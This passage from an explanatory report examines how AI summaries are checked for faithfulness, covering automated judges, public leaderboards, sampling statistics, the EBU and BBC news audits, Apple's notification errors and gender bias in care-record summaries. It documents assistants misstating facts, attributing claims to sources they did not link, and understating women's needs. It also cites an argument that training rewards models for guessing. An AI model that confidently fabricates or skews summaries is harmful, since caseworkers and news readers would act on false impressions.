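### Checking with software

If carefully checking one summary takes twenty minutes, checking 300 takes 100 hours. Most published error rates therefore come from software, which uses one of three main methods.

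An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. *Faithful by Design* (2026) used one to score 1,800 summaries that three language models had written of 200 clinical trials. Each sentence of a summary was counted as faithful if the estimated probability that it followed from the trial record was above 0.5. A summary's score was the share of its sentences counted as faithful.

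Many entailment models cannot process a long document at once. Programs that use them usually search the source for the passages most similar to a summary sentence, score the sentence against each passage and keep the highest score. They then average these scores over all the sentences in the summary. This method can fail when the evidence for a claim is spread over several passages. If page 3 of a case file gives the date of an injury and page 41 the date of a hospital visit, no single passage supports the statement that the patient waited nine days. Averaging can also hide one bad sentence among nineteen good ones, the same fault that Zhang and colleagues found in people.

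Entailment scores can also change when only the wording does. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o reword summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers in ways meant to preserve their meaning. All six automatic metrics they tested were sensitive to the changes to some degree. AlignScore, which is trained partly on entailment, gave paraphrased summaries of the judgments much lower scores than the originals. Some of the new versions may have changed the meaning slightly, but probably not often enough to explain the larger drops.

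The second method is question answering. A program generates questions from the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. From "the home has hired more night staff" it might generate the question "What has the home done about staffing?" The answer from the source note would be "a new rota", and the mismatch would expose the error. The method only catches errors that its questions cover. If they cover who complained about call bells but not how often the delays happened, it will miss that the summary dropped the word "sometimes". Questions generated from the summary also won't find omissions, since a summary that leaves out the complaint prompts no question about it. Questions generated from the source could find them, if they covered the facts the reader needed.

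Mujahid and colleagues tested UniEval, a metric that treats evaluation as question answering, and found that its scores changed under most kinds of rewording. It did worst on negations that kept the meaning the same, such as replacing "tested" with "did not fail to test".

Third, a language model can act as judge. It receives the source, the summary and instructions to look for unsupported claims, and returns a verdict. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that this is often the method that agrees best with people. It is also easy to set up. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a basic language-model judge was competitive with popular specialized detectors, and that all of them had ample room for improvement.

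### How far the software agrees with people

Balanced accuracy is the easiest way to compare detectors. It averages the share of faulty summaries that a detector catches and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for the software company Vectara, tested detectors on four collections with human labels. GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored highest at 77 percent. The best smaller model trained for the purpose scored about 74 percent, and Vectara's own open detector scored 67 percent. On FaithBench, which uses deliberately difficult articles, no method scored above 69 percent. Newer models may well judge better, but they would need to be tested against human labels.

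Plain accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published rates imply that people rated 252 responses as grounded in the source and 68 as ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 33 and wrongly failed 42. GPT-5's plain accuracy was 72 percent and Gemini's was 76 percent, both lower than the 79 percent a judge would have scored by approving everything. Balanced accuracy, which averages the percentages of grounded and ungrounded responses judged correctly, was 70 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Gemini, and would have been 50 percent for the judge that approved everything.

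The judge's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84 percent when Tamber and colleagues gave it nine other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people. This works well for a public test, where every new model summarizes the same articles, but it does not help with a new case file, because nobody has marked errors in summaries of it.

The share of summaries a judge flags can differ greatly from the true error rate, even for the judge that scored 84 percent. That judge caught 322 of 396 faulty summaries (81 percent) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13 percent). Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries are faulty. A judge with the same rates would flag about 41 of the faulty summaries and 126 of the sound ones. It would therefore flag about 17 percent of all the summaries when only 5 percent are faulty, and three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

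The office can correct for this if it has tested the judge on summaries that people have checked. If *m* is the share of all summaries the judge flags, *f* the share of sound ones it flags and *c* the share of faulty ones it catches, the true share of faulty summaries is approximately (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*). Here that gives (0.167 − 0.133) / (0.813 − 0.133), or 5 percent. The office needs to measure *f* and *c* on its own documents, because a judge's accuracy can differ on unfamiliar material. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that language-model judges systematically marked too many errors or too few, depending on the model. Counting shared words worked better there than most of the trained metrics.

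The human labels may also be wrong. If people overlook single errors, a strict judge that finds them will disagree with the labels more often than a lenient judge does, so some verdicts counted as judges' mistakes may be correct. This is another reason to have people label individual claims when testing a judge, even if the judge will later give one verdict per summary.

### What the public tests show

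Two public tests are especially relevant to summarization. Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarize an article. Google's FACTS Grounding test covers summaries and other long answers based on a supplied document. The table gives results from late 2025. Companies have since released new models, and both leaderboards accept new entries, so a buyer should look up the current scores.

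| | Vectara's new leaderboard | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of scores | Late 2025 | December 2025 |
| Documents | Over 7,700 articles in ten fields, including law, medicine and finance | 1,719 requests about documents from fields such as finance, technology, retail, medicine and law |
| Length of documents | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Task | Summaries of at most a fifth of the article's length | Summaries, answers to questions and rewritten documents |
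| Judge | Vectara's own detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| What counts as a failure | The detector scores the summary below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 | At least one unsupported claim, or a response that does not properly address the request |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% failed | 31.0% failed |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% failed | 30.4% failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% failed | 38.2% failed |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% failed | 45.3% failed |

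Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the best result on Vectara's list, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on FACTS Grounding, where 25.8 percent of its responses failed. Gemini 3 Pro was newer than both but came first on neither, although it had the highest overall score in the FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and images. An organization that replaces its summarizer's model with a newer one shouldn't assume that the summaries will become more faithful.

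The same models fail far more often on FACTS Grounding, partly because vague or evasive responses also count as failures there. Some of the failures are probably the judges' mistakes, since the two judges passed 70 percent on average of the 320 responses that people also rated, while the people passed 79 percent. Neither test reports severity, so a wrong middle initial and a wrong dose count the same.

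The error rates Vectara measured rose sharply when it changed its test documents. According to Tamber and colleagues, the original articles had a median length of about 217 words and came from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. Leading models did so well on them that their scores were close together. The new collection is more than seven times as large, and Vectara classes about half of its articles as highly complex, including a technical manual on how the voltages on a chip's pins determine the way a device starts up. Vectara found that hallucination rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher for longer articles.

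The new test was harder than the old one, which used short, mostly simple texts. The models themselves had not become worse. Longer articles also allow longer summaries, which have more sentences that could be wrong. Vectara slightly changed the instructions to the models at the same time, so the change in documents may not explain the whole increase.

Google, by contrast, kept the same documents and requests for version 2 of FACTS Grounding but changed the judges and their instructions. The original judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o (Google DeepMind, 2024). A model's score could change between versions even if its answers stayed the same. A score on either test is hard to interpret without its date and version.

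### From sentences to summaries

Some studies count faulty sentences and others count faulty summaries. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, a summary of *n* sentences has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of sentences are wrong, a 20-sentence summary has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, chance of containing an error. A caseworker who reads ten such summaries has an 87 percent chance of encountering at least one error.

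Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 hallucinated in 6 percent of sentences. At that rate, about 27 percent of five-sentence summaries would contain an error, as would 71 percent of 20-sentence summaries. A vendor advertising "94 percent accuracy" and a critic complaining that most long summaries contain a mistake could both be describing the same results.

Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same surname may get every sentence about them wrong. When errors cluster like this, fewer summaries contain errors at the same error rate per sentence, but those summaries contain more of them. If 1 percent of sentences are wrong, the share of 20-sentence summaries with an error can range from 1 percent, when every sentence in the faulty summaries is wrong, to 20 percent, when no summary has more than one error. The formula's 18 percent is close to the upper limit.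 Counting faulty summaries directly is better where possible.

### What a clean sample proves

If an office checks 300 summaries and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1 percent. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no serious error in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *n* = 300 and *p* = 1 percent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean sample is therefore unlikely but quite possible at a 1 percent error rate, and more likely at any lower rate.

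If *n* checks find no errors, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true error rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, an office would need 3,000 checks without an error.

The rule holds only if the checkers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80 percent, the limit after 300 clean checks rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent. The summaries must also be a random sample of the tool's real work. Checking 300 summaries that a vendor chose for a demonstration shows very little about how often the tool makes serious errors on anyone else's documents.

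### Rare documents, long documents and other languages

An average error rate mostly reflects the most common documents. Suppose that of every 1,000 summaries an office produces, 950 are of routine meetings and 50 are of disciplinary hearings. If the tool makes a serious error in 1 percent of the meeting summaries and 20 percent of the hearing summaries, the average is just under 2 percent. That average would reassure most managers, even though one in five employees at a hearing would have a seriously wrong summary on file.

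A random sample of 300 from this office would include about 15 hearings. If all 15 were clean, the true error rate for hearings could still be as high as 18 percent. (The rule of three gives 20 percent, but it is less exact for small samples.) The office therefore needs to sample hearings separately and take many more than their share of the work would suggest.

Long documents are harder to summarize, and their summaries are harder for software to check. Mujahid and colleagues found that automatic metrics became less reliable on claims that overlapped in meaning with many parts of the source. Such claims are common in good summaries of long documents, because a sentence like "the applicant repeatedly asked for help" condenses many pages. Giving the metrics more text around each passage helped in some fields but did not solve the problem.

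For many languages, there is little evidence about either the summaries or the judges. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested language-model judges on several tasks in languages with few digital resources. It had human ratings in those languages only for translations, so nobody had checked the judges' scores for summaries against human ratings. For translations, the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at between 0.22 and 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) used several judges in a study centered on Bangla summaries. They found that relying on one judge could bias the results, because that judge may be consistently too strict or too lenient.

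Human labels may also be less consistent in some languages. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators compared original texts with versions that might contain an added hallucination. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi. These are good values, but the task was easier than finding an error in a summary without an original version to compare it with. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether people evaluated at least some of the data in each language. An office that summarizes interviews in Pashto or Tigrinya should have people evaluate at least some of the summaries in each language, even if its tool scores very well in English.

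Sampling each type of document separately makes the estimate for each type less precise. An office that can check 300 summaries could divide them equally among routine documents, long files and files in other languages. If it found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3 percent for each group, instead of 1 percent for all documents together. The separate limits are weaker, but they cover the documents on which the tool is most likely to fail.

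## What audits of AI news answers found

Broadcasters and fact-checkers have asked AI assistants questions about the news and graded large numbers of the answers by hand. In the largest of these audits, journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. They graded the whole answer, including the links, and an assistant has to find its sources before it can summarize them. The figure therefore doesn't measure summarization alone, although news reports often present it as an error rate for AI summaries.

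### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity (a search service that answers in prose) 100 questions about the news. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists rated the answers. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the journalists were experts in the topics and that the BBC told the assistants to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC usually blocks the assistants from its website but lifted the block for the test.

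The BBC published the results in February 2025. *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Price, 2025) reports that 51 percent of the answers had significant issues and 91 percent had at least some issues. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025).

The faults varied. According to Gemini's answer on vaping, the National Health Service (NHS) advises smokers to quit by other methods, but the NHS recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit. Copilot's only source for the latest on Scottish independence was a BBC live page from 2022. ChatGPT and Perplexity described a rise in the energy price cap as UK-wide, although the BBC articles they cited said it did not apply to Northern Ireland. Only the energy answers are plainly failures of summarizing, since the assistants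 had the right pages and dropped a qualification. Copilot's mistake was choosing an old page, which would have misled the reader even if summarized perfectly.

### How 22 broadcasters repeated the test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then organized a much larger audit with the BBC, described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 core questions to the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers, with up to 2,760 answers in total (23 × 30 × 4). After the organizers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody had rated, 2,709 remained.

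The broadcasters tested the free versions with default settings, because most people probably use those. At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The questions came from real searches by audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?" The organizers chose the ones that the most broadcasters had published something about, regardless of difficulty, and did not try to trick the assistants. They also had to fix the questions further in advance than the BBC had, so fewer of them concerned stories still changing by the hour.

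In all, 271 journalists rated the answers to the core questions without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes
- sourcing, or whether the linked pages support the claims
- the distinction between opinion and fact
- editorialization, which means adding a value judgement that the cited source does not contain
- context, or whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer

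For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether there was clear evidence for each significant issue.

### What the journalists found

Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31 percent of answers), followed by accuracy (20 percent) and context (14 percent). Confusing opinion with fact was a significant issue in 6 percent.

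The assistants' results look quite different depending on the criterion. The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue. The columns for single criteria are calculated from the EBU's counts. The accuracy column excludes the separate rating for quotes, so its total is 17 percent instead of 20.

| Assistant | Any criterion | Accuracy, without quotes | Direct quotes, where present | Sourcing | Context |
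|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 11% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 4% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 20% | 72% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 11% | 15% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 17% | 12% | 31% | 14% |

Gemini did worst overall by a wide margin, mostly because of problems with its links, but it had the fewest significant factual errors outside quotations. Excluding Gemini, about 34 percent of answers had a significant issue. These figures would give a newsroom worried about credit for its work good reason to avoid Gemini, but they wouldn't give that reason to someone who only wanted the facts.

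Copilot's answers had the most problems with context. Sweden's SVT said this was because they were the shortest of the four assistants' answers, which seems likely, since a shorter answer has to leave more out. Copilot also quoted the least and made the fewest errors in quotes.

Some of the factual errors were basic. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. Other errors concerned the law. Perplexity told Czech Radio's testers that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

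The EBU also ranked the questions by how often the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. The rate was highest for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", at 48 percent, followed by the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake at 47 percent, and the US bombing of Yemen and Trump's calculation of tariffs at 46 percent each. It was 40 percent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 38 percent for "Is climate change getting better?" The rate was lowest, at 9 percent, for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. It was 14 percent for Elon Musk's birthplace, 16 percent each for questions about NASA's stranded astronauts, Zelensky's clothes and Trump's interest in Greenland, and 18 percent for whether Türkiye is in the EU.

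The hard questions involve changing numbers, several actors or disputed judgements, while most of the easy ones have a short, stable answer. The worst question had five times the error rate of the best, even with the same assistants, task and raters. An average over 30 questions therefore depends heavily on which questions the organizers chose.

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results can show a trend. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237. If the answers are treated as independent, that drop is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy problems, from 31 to 25 percent, could be. Gemini's rate of accuracy problems fell the most, from 46 to 25 percent, while the rates for ChatGPT and Perplexity did not fall.

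Two changes between the rounds could have affected this comparison. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which may have hidden some progress. The second round also had fewer fast-moving stories, which probably made the assistants look better.

### What the 45 percent measures

The 45 percent figure comes from chatbots' answers to questions about the news, so it doesn't measure how often language models hallucinate when they summarize a document they are given. Some reports have suggested that these audits tested summarization. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the figures correctly, but its headline refers to summaries. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* says the earlier BBC study gave each chatbot 100 news stories to summarize, but the BBC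 had asked 100 questions.

The 45 percent includes any answer with a significant fault in finding pages, condensing them, linking to them or wording the result. The faults in condensing and wording are mainly the ones that matter to someone using a tool to shorten their own document.

| Where the answer went wrong | Example from the EBU's audit | Could it happen with a supplied document? |
|---|---|---|
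| Finding pages | Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, on the basis of a BBC article from 2006 | Only if the user supplied the old article |
| Condensing | According to ChatGPT, climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024; the source explained that researchers had enough information to study only 29 of them | Yes |
| Crediting a source | Gemini credited claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC | Rarely, because the user knows where the text came from |
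| Wording | Perplexity called Trump's tariff formula "politically motivated", a description missing from both cited articles | Yes |

The weather example is the most useful for judging summaries because its numbers, 25 and 219, are both correct but misleading. A reader would conclude that climate change intensified about 11 percent of the events, but the share was 86 percent among the events that researchers could examine.

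The audit also mixes faithfulness with factuality. Journalists judged accuracy against the facts and sourcing against the linked pages. An answer that faithfully condensed an outdated article failed on accuracy, and a true answer failed on sourcing if it had no link. The EBU counted having no direct link as a significant issue, and 42 percent of Gemini's answers had none. Those answers make up about a tenth of all the answers in the audit.

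The EBU did not publish how many answers it counted in the 45 percent only because of sourcing, but its ranking of the questions allows an estimate. Excluding sourcing problems, the rates were 38 to 48 percent for the six worst questions and 9 to 18 percent for the six best, so the other 18 must lie between 18 and 38 percent. Since each question had about the same number of answers, the average for all 30 must be between about 23 and 35 percent. Sourcing alone therefore accounts for roughly 10 to 22 of the 45 percentage points.

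Of the answers that cited a broadcaster's content, 15 percent misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy, including wrong quotes. This is a better figure for unfaithful summarizing than the 45 percent in the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). The headline is true only if a missing link counts as misrepresenting the news. The 15 percent is a little low because it excludes opinions that an assistant wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

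Even that figure doesn't apply directly to a tool that summarizes supplied documents, because the assistants were answering questions rather than covering the main points of a text, and they often combined several pages from different dates. In Vectara's test from late 2025, which did use supplied articles, several large models also had failure rates above 10 percent. The two tests differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence.

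The audit also did not measure omissions, which matter a great deal in office summaries. The journalists judged context by what a non-expert needed to understand the answer. They did not list the important facts in each cited article and count the missing ones, so the 14 percent for context is not an omission rate. A summary that left out the residents' complaint at Harbour Road might pass if the question was about the fire alarm.

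An organization should not put a minutes summarizer in a higher tier because of the 45 percent figure. If the summarizer also searches the web, the audit is much more relevant, and the organization should test searching and summarizing separately.

### The prompt, the raters and the missing baseline

Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The broadcasters included it to see how assistants treated their journalism. Journalists noted false or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The EBU suspects that the instruction encouraged Gemini to name a broadcaster without linking to it. If so, part of Gemini's bad result may come from the test itself.

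The instruction could also have helped the assistants by pointing them to reliable news sites. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their pages but lifted the blocks for the test. With those blocks in place, an assistant might have had to rely on weaker sources. It is hard to tell whether these conditions made the results better or worse than what users usually get.

The raters worked for the publishers whose content the assistants were using, and those publishers have an interest in the outcome. The EBU is pressing regulators to act against AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but every rater still knew that an AI had written the answers and may have been inclined to mark them all harshly.

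This matters most for the line between "some" and "significant" issues. Thirty-six percent of the answers had only lesser issues, so slightly stricter or more lenient journalists could have changed the headline figure substantially. It matters less for plain errors, such as naming the wrong pope, which anyone would mark down. But when Gemini listed SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, SVT called it "deeply troubling", while a reader who only wanted to know about Hungary might have considered it minor.

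Individual broadcasters found significant issues in 26 to 67 percent of answers. DW found them in 53 percent of the answers it reviewed, and accuracy problems in 29 percent. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would put most broadcasters within 9 points of 45 percent. The rest of the spread must come from real differences between languages and sources, or from differences between raters. The EBU warns against ranking countries or languages on this evidence. It gave the journalists shared definitions and examples, but it does not report how often two of them agreed on the same answer.

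The audit also had no human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make the same types of error, but argues that they have processes for correcting them. A fairer test would have had journalists answer some of the questions briefly under a time limit, and mixed their answers in with the assistants'. The sourcing criterion would need adjusting first, because under the audit's rules every radio bulletin would have a significant issue simply for lacking links.

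The audit can show that assistants make serious mistakes about the news, but because it has no baseline, it can't show that people would be better informed without them. For many users, the realistic alternative is a glance at search results or a friend's account of what happened.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's summaries of news alerts are a purer case of summarizing, because the feature worked from current text and did not have to search for anything. It condensed alerts from a phone's apps into a short text for the lock screen.

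In December 2024, one of these notifications made it look as if BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself, which he had not. The BBC complained to Apple. Owen (2025) reports that Apple suspended the AI-generated notifications in January 2025. Apple brought news summaries back later that year in iOS 26 as an optional feature, with a warning that summarizing might change a headline's meaning.

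A headline is already a summary, and almost every word in it matters, so a model that shortens it further can easily change who did what. The notification also appeared under the BBC's name, so a reader who trusted the BBC had little reason to open the original. Yet if we judged by the task alone, few uses of AI would look safer, because the source is a sentence or two, nobody makes an official decision with the result, and the original is one tap away.

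The case does not show how often the feature was wrong. Calculating that would require Apple to publish how many alerts it summarized and how many of those summaries were false. Apple has so many users that even a very low error rate would regularly produce false news.

Apple stopped the errors by suspending the feature. Its warning leaves them in place and works only if readers check the summaries.

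### What the AI companies replied

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the BBC's first audit in a statement quoted by DW, saying that the company supports publishers by helping 300 million weekly users find quality content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". The spokesperson did not dispute or explain the BBC's error rates in the statement.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by OpenAI researchers that the EBU cites, argues that training and tests reward models for guessing when they are uncertain. This fits what the journalists saw, since assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first round. Assistants would probably make fewer errors if they admitted more often that they did not know, but users might find them less helpful.

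Google seems to have raised a different objection in August 2026, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that chatbots had repeated misinformation about wars, AI-generated images and the royal family. Google apparently replied that the Gemini website had "consistently debunked" the claims. Full Fact had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro through the interface for software developers, because outsiders can't tell which version a person gets in the app.

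The objection is reasonable, since an app can add web searches and instructions that the model alone lacks. Outside audits are difficult because, if Google does not tell users which model answers them, a tester cannot be sure of testing the right one. The EBU avoided this problem by testing the consumer versions, although it could not find out which models Copilot and Perplexity were running.

### Newer tests, and which results are out of date

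In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no further round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the October 2025 results. One reason may be that checking a single answer could take the journalists several hours. Meanwhile, the share of people in the Reuters Institute's surveys who use chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in 2025 to 10 percent in 2026.

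Other organizations have published newer tests. They use different questions and scoring, so their results cannot simply extend the EBU's figures.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (autumn 2026), Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions.

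Full Fact still found chatbots presenting outdated policies and figures as current. Several models also presented a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, much as ChatGPT and Perplexity had done with the energy price cap in the BBC's first audit. The EBU's testers put each question to an assistant only once per broadcaster and language. Full Fact asked daily and found that a chatbot could give materially different answers to the same question over time, so one good answer is weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than it might seem.

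NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran a harder test in August 2026, using queries based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

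Unlike the EBU's test, this one compared chatbots with a search engine, and it showed that they can be an improvement, at least when the danger is foreign propaganda. The weaker result for summaries above search results is just as important for risk tiers, because both products find pages and condense them, so a tier based on the task would treat them alike. A search summary may come from a faster and cheaper model, or give less space to warnings, but the result alone does not show which of these matters.

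NewsGuard's regular audits give less favourable results because they use claims that the testers already know to be false. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that ten chatbots gave false information in one of three answers in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. The rate was still above 28 percent in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots and ten false claims. These audits measure resistance to misinformation, so they provide little evidence about how chatbots answer ordinary questions.

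A May 2026 test by Forum AI also shows how much the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The lower figure is still bad, and it is the relevant one for judging whether the answers were true.

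Some of the EBU's 2025 findings are probably out of date. Gemini's 72 percent rate of sourcing problems is the most likely to have changed, because it depended largely on how one model presented links, which a company can change without improving the model's reading comprehension. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to a GPT-5 model by October 2025. The ranking of the four assistants is also unreliable now. The overall rate of problems may well have fallen, since the answers the BBC tested improved within six months, but nobody can say by how much without repeating the audit.

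The problems with old information and missing qualifications have lasted longer. Full Fact found both in 2026, almost two years after the BBC's first test and with newer models. Better reading alone is also less likely to fix them, since an assistant that reads an old page correctly can still give an outdated answer if a newer page has replaced it.

In the EBU's audit, 12 percent of the answers with direct quotes had a significant problem with the quotes, close to the 13 percent in the BBC's first round. This result is the easiest to update, because a publisher can search the cited articles for the quoted words in seconds, without a panel of journalists.

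## Summaries that mislead without a false statement

Checking a summary claim by claim exposes most invented facts, but it helps much less when every claim is correct and the overall impression is wrong. Suppose a summary of the inspector's note on Harbour Road reads:

> Medicines were in order and the home tested its fire alarm in February. Seven of the nine residents the inspector spoke to did not report long waits for night staff. A new rota starts in April.

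Two residents complained and seven did not, so a checker would have to label the claim about the seven as supported. A careful reader could work out that there were two complaints, but most readers would probably conclude that the nights were going well. A manager with twenty such notes to read would visit another home first.

Misleading emphasis depends on the whole text, so checking claims one at a time won't reveal it. Checking the summary against a list of facts the reader needed can also miss a fact that the summary states more weakly or strongly than the source does. Researchers have measured distortions like these in summaries of care records, scientific papers and product reviews.

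### Mr Smith and Mrs Smith

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a summary of someone's care needs changes with the person's gender. When social workers at a London council assess an older person, they write a "pen portrait" of the person's needs. Rickman took portraits of 617 people, each 200 to 500 words, and used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the gender swapped. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became a Mr Smith of the same age and mobility. Rickman left out portraits that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy.

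Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. Two were from 2024 (Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3), and two were older models included for comparison (BART and T5). The result was 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6), or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

Rickman compared the male and female summaries by using programs that score how positive or negative a sentence sounds, counting words on four themes, and counting individual words. The male and female versions of each portrait used the theme words equally often, so a consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarizing.

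| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements, such as "rude" | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5 percent more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8 percent more about mental health. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the difference for appearance. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure.

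Individual words differed more between men and women. Of the 19 times "disabled" appeared in Gemma's summaries, 18 referred to men. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women. "Despite" was more common for women, often in sentences about how well they managed despite their impairments.

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man who lived alone and had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same text had a woman's name, the summary included the sentence "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both descriptions could be true of the same person, but a caseworker would see only one and would have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

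The differences came mostly from leaving things out or describing them vaguely. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term appeared in a summary but not in its source. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's described them as "health complications", which is accurate but gives a care manager little information.

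The word counts are better evidence than the example pairs. Language models choose words partly at random, so a difference between any two summaries of the same text could be a coincidence. A consistent difference across thousands of summaries is much harder to explain by chance. Rickman found similar results in an earlier working paper that used about 400 synthetic case notes. The scores for positive and negative language are weaker evidence. Scores from the two programs Rickman used were barely correlated (0.09), although both programs rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive.

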